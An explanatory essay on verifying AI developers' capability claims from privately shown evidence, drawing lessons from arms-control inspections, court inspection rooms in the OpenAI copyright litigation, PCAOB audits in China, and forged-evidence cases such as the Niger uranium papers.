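# Verifying AI developers' capability claims from evidence that is shown but not released

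## What it means to show evidence without releasing it

AI developers often support claims about their systems' capabilities with evidence that only a few outsiders may see. For example, a company may show its test logs to an evaluation group, or an unpublished proof to a committee of academics, and then publish only the conclusion. Everyone else has to judge the claim from what the company and the reviewers it chose say about it. Weapons inspectors, courts, financial auditors and scientists faced versions of this problem long before AI companies did.

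On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters on a call that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reported the same day that outsiders had nothing to read yet. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), has the same date and came with a write-up and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI also made claims about how the model reached its solution. One was that nobody had looked at the private data of two mathematicians who had used its products while working on closely related problems. The announcement contained no records that would let a reader check this.

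### Holder, inspector and audience

Showing evidence without releasing it involves three parties. The *holder* has the evidence and decides who may see it, unless that is set by law. The *inspector* is an outsider who sees the evidence and reports on it. The *audience* is everyone who must judge the capability claim without seeing the evidence. A *capability claim* is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, or about how it achieved a result.

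A later OpenAI result had all three. In October 2026 the company announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, and it gave the material to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. On 10 November the five said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the Lean code, about a million lines, but held back the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Physicists outside the committee could run the code but had to take the committee's word for anything in the longer document.

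The inspector's knowledge does not pass automatically to the audience, because she has seen the records and the audience has just her statement. That statement is only as reliable as her observation, her competence and her freedom to report bad news. Suppose that she endorses nearly every true claim but also one false claim in ten, because she missed something, was pressured or was shown a misleading selection of documents. Her endorsement then multiplies the audience's odds on the claim by only about ten, however conclusive the documents looked to her. A reader who had put the odds at twenty to one against the claim should now put them at two to one against.

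When evidence is not released, the audience also can't check it for errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that the company at first believed its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed its view after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. If only one friendly reader had seen the attempt in private, the error might have gone unnoticed.

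### Six steps of access

Access comes in degrees. From weakest to strongest:

1. In a bare assertion the holder states the claim and shows nothing. A formal statement of this sort, which no inspector has checked, is an *attestation*.
2. In a *briefing* the holder presents findings, and perhaps takes questions, but keeps the underlying records closed.
3. In a supervised viewing the inspector reads *raw data*, meaning the original transcripts, logs or outputs before anyone selects or summarises them, while the holder's staff look on. The inspector leaves with notes at most.
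4. In an analysis on the holder's premises, or inside its computer systems, the inspector can search, count and recompute.
5. With a copy to keep, the inspector can repeat the analysis months later, when somebody raises a question that nobody thought of at the time.
6. After public release the audience can do all of this for itself.

These steps rank what the inspector is free to do with the material, not how informative it is. An inspector who keeps a copy of ten transcripts that the holder picked may well know less than one who spent a supervised afternoon opening any file she liked.

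Other writers divide the scale differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists levels of assurance separately from types of access. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would release their evidence publicly, or show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even confidential review is impossible, they would state the claim and explain why no outsider may review the evidence. The proposal is useful because it attaches a consequence to each tier. A claim whose evidence no outsider may review can stay in the paper as context, but the authors may not use it to support a conclusion such as "below the threshold of concern".

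### Authentic, complete, and to the point

At any level of access, the value of the evidence depends on whether it is authentic, whether it is complete, and whether it supports the claim. Evidence is authentic if it is unaltered and comes from where the holder says it does. It is complete if it includes everything that bears on the claim.

Evidence can be genuine and still be incomplete or fail to support the company's claim. A transcript of a model breaking into a test server may be genuine and show exactly what the company says, but the inspector may never have opened the folder containing ninety-nine failed attempts. Or the inspector may get the whole folder, all of it genuine, and find that the test server was far easier to break into than the systems the company talks about. For this second problem, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming,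 what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

The Yang–Mills proof raised almost only this question of support, since a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid and forgery was hardly a worry. The committee had to establish whether the theorem proved was the one announced, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) put it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. In early November Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim turned out to be slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Knowing that the computer had accepted the proof would not have revealed this problem. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

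### Results, processes, levels and absences

How badly selection hurts depends on what the holder is claiming.

Withholding evidence weakens a *result* claim ("the model proved this") least, because the proof is itself the evidence and is valid however many attempts the developer discarded. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. They can do that from the proof alone.

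No sample can prove a *process* claim ("it did so without human help"), because one email or prompt outside the sample could refute it. Sometimes the holder of the evidence cannot rule out such a refutation either. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an OpenAI mathematician told a press briefing the company had not prompted its models with the rival mathematicians' work. Yet OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from those mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve the models.

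To check a *level* claim ("it succeeds 80% of the time"), an inspector has to see every run, or a sample that the holder did not choose, because a model with a low success rate can still produce many successful runs. She also needs to know the test conditions, because small changes in them can change the score a lot. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress, on a version of the test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

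An *absence* claim ("it cannot do this") has the further difficulty that a failed test shows only that the model did not do the task for these testers, with these tools and this many attempts. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and poor elicitation looks just like inability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a set of hacking tests on which a model from Meta scored 5%; other researchers reran them with better elicitation and reached 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model was not in fact dangerous, but that Meta's grounds for saying so were worthless. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

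Process and absence claims are therefore the hardest to check from selected evidence, since both are about what lies outside the selection. Absence claims are the harder of the two, because even a complete archive of tests shows only what the testers tried, whereas a complete archive could in principle settle whether a person helped the model. To check an absence claim, an inspector may learn more from an hour with the model than from all of the logs. Published reports have given little help with either kind of claim. Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a reporting standard called STREAM. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what finding would have overturned its conclusions.

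### Why holders withhold

Holders usually give one of four reasons for withholding evidence. Logs and test set-ups can reveal trade secrets about how a company builds its models, expose weaknesses in its security, or contain users' private conversations. The material may also be open to misuse, as with a model's answers to questions about biological weapons. Test-makers also worry that published questions will leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test.

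All of these can be good reasons, but a company with weak evidence can give them too, and the audience cannot tell from the reason alone whether the evidence is strong. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes this point about the AI industry in general. It argues that companies in a race are tempted to overstate what their systems do, and that limits on outside access, which they commonly justify by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, make this easier.

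Secrecy does not explain everything that developers leave out. A company can publish the score at which it would call a model dangerous without giving away much to an attacker or a competitor. But according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI said in 2025 that its models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level hacking challenges, of which its Deep Research system had solved 70%, and never said what score would be sufficient. Secrecy also does not explain why developers would leave out a comparison with human experts. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

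The Yang–Mills committee had a different reason. It wanted to check the proof before distributing it. The problems it found, the weak theorem and a failure to credit earlier work properly, persuaded Douglas and colleagues that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile. But a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site. A later post there, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complained that a month of secrecy had kept knowledgeable people from challenging claims OpenAI had already made in public. That objection seems right about the order of events, because checking a result before announcing it does the audience no harm, while checking it afterwards leaves a public claim that nobody can test. On 25 November the committee released everything it had, marked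 what it had not yet assessed, and accepted that a group that applies a policy of delay should not be the one to set it.

### How much the public can check for itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic exercise, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The team rewrote its indicators and scored several companies for the first time, and it collected the information itself for six of the 13 companies, whereas in 2024 it relied on reports that the companies submitted. Most companies scored in both years also lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and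 Amazon 2. This comparison leaves out the newly scored companies, but the new indicators still affect it. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some disclosures stopped. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies published many results from capability tests but seldom enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

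Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined whether a reader can validate a developer's claim using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, and no access to the developer's evaluation setting.

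Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its figure is uncertain. If the 61 claims were a random sample, sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere from about 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share the same faults, which widens the range. The rubric was also custom-made, and a different one could give a different answer. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from model cards (short public descriptions of a model) and benchmark reports on a three-point scale, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worse, at 26.3% and 28.1%. "Well supported" is a looser standard than "directly verifiable", so the two audits do not contradict each other. Neither tested whether the claims were true. Some of the 48 or so that failed Chaudhury's rubric may be accurate, and an inspector may have confirmed a few of them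 in private, but a reader with only the public documents could not tell which claims these were.

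## Rules that let inspectors look without taking the evidence away

Before an inspector can confirm a claim in private, she and the holder of the evidence must settle what she may open, what she may carry out of the building, and what happens if the holder refuses a request. Arms-control treaties, American courts and the US regulator of auditors all have detailed rules for this.

### Managed access in arms control

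Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection* of a site on the other's territory. The inspectors work for the Convention's own organisation, the OPCW, and none of them may be a national of either state. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can insist on *managed access*, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the order of events:

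1. The inspected state learns which site is meant at least 12 hours before the team is due to land.
2. Within 12 hours of the landing it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over this watch when they reach the perimeter.
3. Site staff brief the team and point out what they consider sensitive. The team then writes a plan naming the places it wants to see.
4. The two sides negotiate access to each place. The state must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its landing.
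5. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.

During the visit the state may clear away papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also open only some of its buildings, but then the inspectors choose which. If something were hidden in two of twenty buildings and the inspectors picked ten at random, they would miss both about one time in four.

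If the state covers or closes something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspicion. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. "Reasonable effort" is vague, and the inspectors can't remove the cover themselves, but their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job. The inspected state sees a draft and may ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides whether to do so.

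Part II of the same annex, which contains the general rules for inspections, covers photographs and samples. The host takes the photographs at the inspectors' request, the inspectors check that each one shows what they asked for, and both sides keep a copy. The host's staff also take the samples while the inspectors watch, unless the two sides have agreed that the inspectors may take them. The inspectors may analyse samples on site with approved equipment they have brought, and the host may keep a portion of each sample. Because both sides hold the same photographs and material, neither can easily misdescribe them later.

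The main weakness is that a state has time to remove evidence. A state that gets the minimum warning can have five days between hearing of the inspection and opening the site, and for up to the first 24 hours nobody has to record what leaves. Inspectors may never search people or private cars leaving the site. Five days would be ample time to delete computer files, though it is not long for dismantling a chemical plant. Another weakness is that no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so governments had tried the procedure only in rehearsals.

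The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, adopted managed access after its experience in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited the facilities Iraq had declared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, teams that went in after the war found an extensive secret weapons programme that the annual inspections had almost entirely missed. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol, a template agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

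Article 7 of the protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, the safety and security of the site, or knowledge that would help others build weapons. Unlike the chemical treaty, it does not list what the state may cover or switch off, but the arrangements must not prevent the Agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a state cannot give any access to a location, Article 5 requires it to try to satisfy the Agency by other means, such as access to a neighbouring location. Article 6 lets inspectors collect environmental samples themselves, which removes one opportunity for the host to interfere.

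### Inspection rooms in litigation

In American lawsuits, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, a process called *discovery*. Companies have long objected to handing over source code, since a competitor could use it. The usual solution is an inspection room. Under the model order that the federal court for Northern California publishes for patent cases, the company puts its code on a computer with no network connection, where the other side's lawyers and experts can read it. They may request paper copies of limited portions needed for court filings, but not to read the code elsewhere. The experts may not work for a party or for one of its competitors. Under an optional clause, anyone who has read the code may not work on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends.

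Courts have applied this arrangement to AI. In the case between The New York Times and OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room cut off from the internet, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). A group of authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its training data in a similar room at the company's San Francisco office. The terms included a non-disclosure agreement, a visitors' log and a ban on copying any of the data into notes, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024).

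The most detailed of these rules to be made public concern Microsoft, the other main defendant in the Times case. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers data used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models:

- The inspectors work on a secured laptop and may not bring in phones, cameras or drives. Their searches can run day and night.
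- They may ask Microsoft to install their own software if they supply it seven days ahead. Microsoft must approve it and may not withhold approval unreasonably.
- They may not copy training data into their notes, but they may record statistics such as the number of matches, file sizes and match scores. At the end of each day they take the notes away on a drive while Microsoft's side watches.
- Microsoft may watch them through the day only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying. They have a separate room to talk in, which it may not monitor.
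- To get an extract for a court filing, they save it in a special folder. Microsoft then has seven business days to produce it or object, and if the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

The inspectors may therefore search the data that Microsoft has put on the machine however they like. They depend on Microsoft to have included everything relevant, though they keep the right to ask for more.

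### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming they had copied millions of its articles. Much of the case depends on which articles OpenAI used to train its models, and only the company's own files, several hundred terabytes of text, can show this. Under the *Stipulation and Order* (2024) governing the inspection, OpenAI supplied a secured laptop linked to a host computer, with a directory describing what was on it.

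In a joint letter to the court dated 1 November 2024, The Times and the other newspapers in the case complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week of the inspection. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down running searches. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had overloaded the system with badly constructed searches and had asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that did not exist. By then the newspapers had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works. They wanted OpenAI either to finish the searching itself or to admit which works it had used.

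Two weeks later, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' search data from one of the two virtual machines the company had set up for them, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers to the court, reported in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the results no longer showed where in the training data the articles had been. The lawyers said a week's work had to be redone, though they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. It said the newspapers had asked for the settings change that caused the problem, and that the affected drive was meant only for temporary storage.

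Mealey's *Judge: OpenAI Must Produce Social Media* (2024) reported that in early December the two sides were still arguing before the judge over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or only reformatted it. In a later motion that recounted the episode, the News Plaintiffs (2026) mentioned no ruling on who was at fault. They said they had to spend another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. This moved part of the searching from the inspector to the holder, which saved the newspapers some labour but made them more dependent on OpenAI's word for the results.

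The court was firmer when the same issue came up over ChatGPT's conversation logs. To see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles, the newspapers asked for 120 million conversations and provisionally accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI (2025) then proposed to pick out the potentially relevant ones itself, partly by *n-gram matching*, a search for short runs of words that also occur in the articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over the whole sample with users' identities removed, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

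OpenAI had by then delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". The newspapers add that more than 1.7 million of the conversations were substitutes, because OpenAI had deleted some of the original selections and failed to process others. They also accuse the company of telling the court for two years that it could not search its data for their articles, when it had already done so.

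In April 2026 Wang found that OpenAI's witness on these matters had come badly prepared, and ordered him back for another three and a half hours of questioning. A news report reposted by Currier says that she put off a decision on penalties but warned that she might impose fines or recommend treating some of his answers as admissions. In July the newspapers asked the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and to tell the jury so. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI answered in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case. The accusations are one side's account, but the dispute shows that a court, unlike a private inspector, can question the holder's staff under oath and, if the holder has withheld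 evidence, treat the disputed fact as proved against the holder.

### Audit files in China and Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's *work papers*, the file of evidence behind the auditor's opinion on a company's accounts, to see whether the auditor checked enough. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from inspecting fully in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets, though they were willing to show some files with sensitive passages removed.

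The PCAOB would not accept redacted files. An auditor's opinion depends on details such as a bank's confirmation of a balance or the name of a large customer, and an inspector who cannot see them cannot tell whether the auditor checked them properly, or at all. Redaction would also have let the Chinese authorities decide, passage by passage, what the inspectors could find fault with. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 supported the PCAOB's position. It bars a company's shares from trading in the US if, for three years running, a foreign authority's position keeps the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor "completely". Congress later shortened this to two years. Partial access did not meet the law's requirement, and in December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it did not have complete access in mainland China or Hong Kong.

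On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and its finance ministry. According to the PCAOB, it could now choose which audit firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete work papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on the audits. Some information, such as personal data, would be view-only, meaning that inspectors could read it in full but not take it away. The same day, the Chinese regulator instead emphasized that the files would reach the Americans through the Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. Neither side published the text of the agreement.

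The PCAOB tested the agreement before declaring that it had access. That autumn it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December it announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its determination of the year before. The inspection reports came out in May 2023. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB said that such results were not unusual for a first inspection. They are also some evidence that the access was real, because authorities that controlled which files the inspectors saw would be unlikely to have shown them seven deficient audits.

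### Choosing, refusing and keeping copies

| | Chemical weapons treaty | IAEA protocol | Court inspection room | PCAOB in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the material | Another state names the site; inspectors and host negotiate access within it | The Agency, within the protocol's terms | The holder supplies the data, under court orders; the inspector searches it | The PCAOB |
| Inspector's own tools | Yes, from an approved list | Yes, including sampling and radiation detectors | Yes, if the holder approves the software | Mainly reading and interviews |
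| What leaves the room | Photographs, some samples, a report | Samples and measurements | Notes, statistics and limited extracts | Whatever the PCAOB needs, except view-only data |
| Who settles disputes | The two sides on site, then the treaty's Executive Council | The Agency's Board of Governors | The judge | The PCAOB decides whether access was complete |
| What refusal costs | Possible loss of treaty rights and referral to the UN | Possible referral to the UN Security Council | Fines, legal costs, facts taken as proved | A US trading ban for the companies audited |

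An inspector's right to choose what to examine matters more than the right to keep copies, because a copy only preserves what the holder let the inspector see. The IAEA could have kept copies of everything at Iraq's declared sites and still missed the secret programme. The PCAOB had to leave some personal data behind in Hong Kong but still found serious faults in most of the audits it inspected.

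But an inspector can choose only among things that she knows exist. The PCAOB can choose from an independent list, because every company listed in the US discloses who audits it. The newspapers suing OpenAI had no such list. They could search whatever was on the company's machines, but say that they learned only in 2026, from the recalled witness, what some of its other datasets contained. An evaluator who visits an AI company usually lacks a list too, because no public register shows which tests the company has run. The right to choose helps her little unless she also has a full inventory and someone who must answer questions about it.

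A penalty for refusing inspection changes both what holders do and what the audience can infer from a refusal. Without a penalty, many honest holders will refuse just to save trouble. Suppose that 60% of honest holders and 80% of dishonest ones would refuse. A refusal then raises the odds that a holder is dishonest by only a third. If a penalty cuts these figures to 5% and 50%, a refusal multiplies the odds by ten, and the share of dishonest holders who let the inspector in rises from 20% to 50%.

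China's case fits this, though it is only one case. More than a decade of talks had not produced full access, and the agreement came 20 months after Congress threatened the trading ban. The ban would have hurt Chinese companies rather than the officials refusing access, but the officials evidently cared enough about those companies to agree. The treaty penalties look weaker because they depend on votes by other governments and, in the Security Council, on the absence of a veto. An evaluator whose access rests only on a contract with an AI company may have no penalty to invoke.

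Copies are still useful after the visit, which is why the court's rules allow extracts and the PCAOB insisted on keeping what it needed. An inspector also needs to keep her own work. In November 2024 the newspapers lost the results of their own searches, which were stored on OpenAI's machine. The rules for Microsoft's data, which the parties agreed four months later, let inspectors take their notes and match counts away every evening. This does the holder little harm, whereas handing over copies of the evidence itself could expose the secrets it most wants to protect. An inspector with limited bargaining power would therefore do well to give up most copies of the evidence in return for the freedom to choose what to open.

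## How inspectors establish that evidence is genuine

An inspector who is allowed to open any file still has to authenticate it by establishing its *origin* (where it came from) and its *integrity* (whether anyone has altered it since). Authenticating a file does not show that its contents are true.

A genuine document can be false. A minister can lie in a letter that he really did write, and a test log straight from a company's servers can record a wrong score because the scoring program had a bug. A scan may match the original in every detail, but an outsider cannot prove this if nobody will produce the original. Exposing a forgery does not refute the claim it was meant to support, since people sometimes forge evidence of things that really happened.

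### Custody and the ranking of evidence

The usual way to protect the integrity of evidence is a *chain of custody*, a record of who held it from collection to examination. If police seize a hard drive, an officer seals and numbers it, and everyone who handles it afterwards signs and dates the record. If the record has a gap, the inspector cannot rule out tampering, and the laboratory's results, however exact, describe only the item the laboratory received, which may not be what the police seized.

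United Nations investigators in Syria in 2013, who included experts from the OPCW, would not treat a government's sample as proof of a chemical attack without a chain of custody. This limited what they could conclude. Several governments, including Britain, France, Russia and Syria, had sent the UN their own findings about alleged attacks, some with laboratory results. In their final report, in December 2013, the investigators wrote that credible information supported the allegation of an attack at Khan al-Asal in March, but that they could not verify it independently because they had neither first-hand information about the weapon nor samples with a chain of custody.

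The investigators reached a much firmer conclusion about the attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August. They were already in the city, and within days they collected soil, traces from the rockets and survivors' blood themselves. For Jobar, they had no complete chain of custody but could establish part of it afterwards. The Syrian government gave them blood it had taken from soldiers, and they used DNA to confirm whose it was. The blood tested positive for sarin, a nerve agent. However, DNA cannot show where a soldier was exposed, and the investigators did not consider the link between the soldiers and the site established.

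The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence treats original documents as more reliable than photocopies and scans, evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than the company's own records. Auditors must also get a letter in which the company's managers attest that what they told the auditor is true. Under the standards, this letter is not sufficient evidence on its own, because the managers who sign it are the people whose figures the auditor is checking.

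An auditor who wants to confirm a bank balance writes to the bank herself and has it reply directly to her. If the company's finance director hands her the bank's letter instead, she has to trust both the bank and the finance director. Auditing standards don't expect auditors to be experts in detecting forged documents, so getting the letter through a route the company doesn't control protects them better than examining it closely.

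The ranking is only a rule of thumb. An original can be a forgery, and a poor copy can be enough to expose one.

### The Niger uranium papers

In 2002 the American and British governments suspected that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa. The American evidence included papers that appeared to record a sale by Niger. According to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, a CIA chronology from April 2003, a journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama* gave copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. Her source wanted 15,000 euros to let her publish them. The embassy sent the papers to the State Department, but the CIA did not keep a set. A CIA officer discovered this only in January 2003, after State Department analysts warned the agency that the papers might be forgeries.

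The IAEA had been asking for the documents since September 2002, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. It got them in February 2003, apparently through a misunderstanding. The CIA sent copies in the original language to Vienna and New York with a note that the information could go to the inspectors, and the recipients took this as permission to hand over the documents themselves.

American officials also briefed the IAEA on 4 and 5 February. They said they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims, but were still concerned. This briefing alone would have given the IAEA almost nothing to test. But the IAEA also had the papers, and the head of its Iraq team, Jacques Baute, needed only hours and a few Google searches to see that they were crude forgeries, as a reporter recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023).

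Forged documents about Iraq's reported interest in buying uranium from Niger contained some obvious mistakes. Prospect reported that one letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, which anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could have found, and that another had an obviously faked signature of Niger's president. The IAEA then compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with other correspondence from Niger's government and discussed the charges with both Niger and Iraq, according to VOA. It gave the United States its analysis on 3 March 2003. Four days later its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were "unfounded", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying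 Uranium From Niger* (2003), dated 11 March, did not dispute the finding.

The IAEA did this with copies. It did not need the original ink or paper because the errors were in the names, dates and layout, but it did need the text in the original language. The CIA received a translation on 7 February, and according to the Office of the Vice President's file, translation had removed the main forensic clues, which were errors of format and grammar.

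That file also shows how one document can look like several. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and indicated that French officials believed it, which seemed to be independent support. In early March 2003 Baute told American diplomats that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents, and that they seemed embarrassed after a second look. Suppose a report of a sale is ten times as likely if the sale is real as if it is not. Two independent reports then multiply the odds of a sale by a hundred, but two reports based on the same documents multiply them by only ten. Neither report is evidence of a sale once the documents turn out to be forged.

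The forgery did not settle whether Iraq had wanted uranium from Niger. A former senior official of Niger had told the CIA's source that he believed an Iraqi delegation in 1999 was interested in discussing a purchase, though he also said that no transfers to rogue states had taken place. The forgery did not make his account more or less reliable. The IAEA's other inquiries found nothing to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium.

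### The "alleged studies" file on Iran

In 2004 American intelligence acquired a file about secret nuclear weapons research in Iran. Most of it was electronic and had allegedly come from a laptop stolen from an Iranian researcher. Common Dreams (2008) reported that outsiders still did not know who had supplied the file. The IAEA, which learned of it in 2005, called it the "alleged studies". The file described three projects: one to process uranium, one to test high explosives, and one to redesign the nose of a missile to carry a new payload.

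The IAEA put the allegations to Iran in early 2008, and Iran replied in May with 117 pages, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Iran accepted that some of the information was correct, such as the names of people and organisations, but said the documents were forged and the data fabricated, mainly citing faults of form and format. It also complained that it had seen the documents only on a screen and could not prove a forgery without copies. In a statement that appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran said that the United States had refused permission to hand over written copies and that its own experts had worked from a slide presentation. Iran counted 86 pages, while the IAEA later put the whole file at over a thousand.

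The IAEA said it regretted not being able to give Iran copies. In September 2008, ElBaradei called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the IAEA share them (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2008). Iran's envoy wrote to him that the United States had handed over no originals because it had only forgeries, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. The inference is weak, since an intelligence service with a genuine file would also refuse if the originals could identify the person who stole them. But the refusal prevented the supposed sender's government from comparing the documents with its own correspondence, a test that had worked on the Niger papers.

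Iran could have supplied material to compare with the file. The IAEA asked it to say which parts were correct and which were invented, and to provide interviews with people named in the documents and access to three workshops. It also asked for the originals of letters and contracts involving Kimia Maadan, an Iranian company, which Iran agreed were real. Iran had provided none of this by September 2008. It said that answering some of the questions would expose secrets about its conventional missiles, and the IAEA offered to discuss ways to protect them. An innocent state might still have refused, but Iran could hardly blame the lack of copies for not producing its own letters.

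The journalist Gareth Porter made the strongest public case that the file was forged. He pointed out that the documents had no security markings, though they supposedly concerned some of Iran's most sensitive military secrets. An IAEA official conceded to him that this could damage the documents' credibility, but said it was "not a killer argument", because the states that supplied them might say they had removed the markings themselves. Porter replied in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (Common Dreams, 2009) that an intelligence agency would have little reason to remove marks that helped to prove the documents genuine. Both explanations are possible, and an inspector who has only an altered or incomplete copy cannot tell whether an oddity came from a forger or from the person who made the copy.

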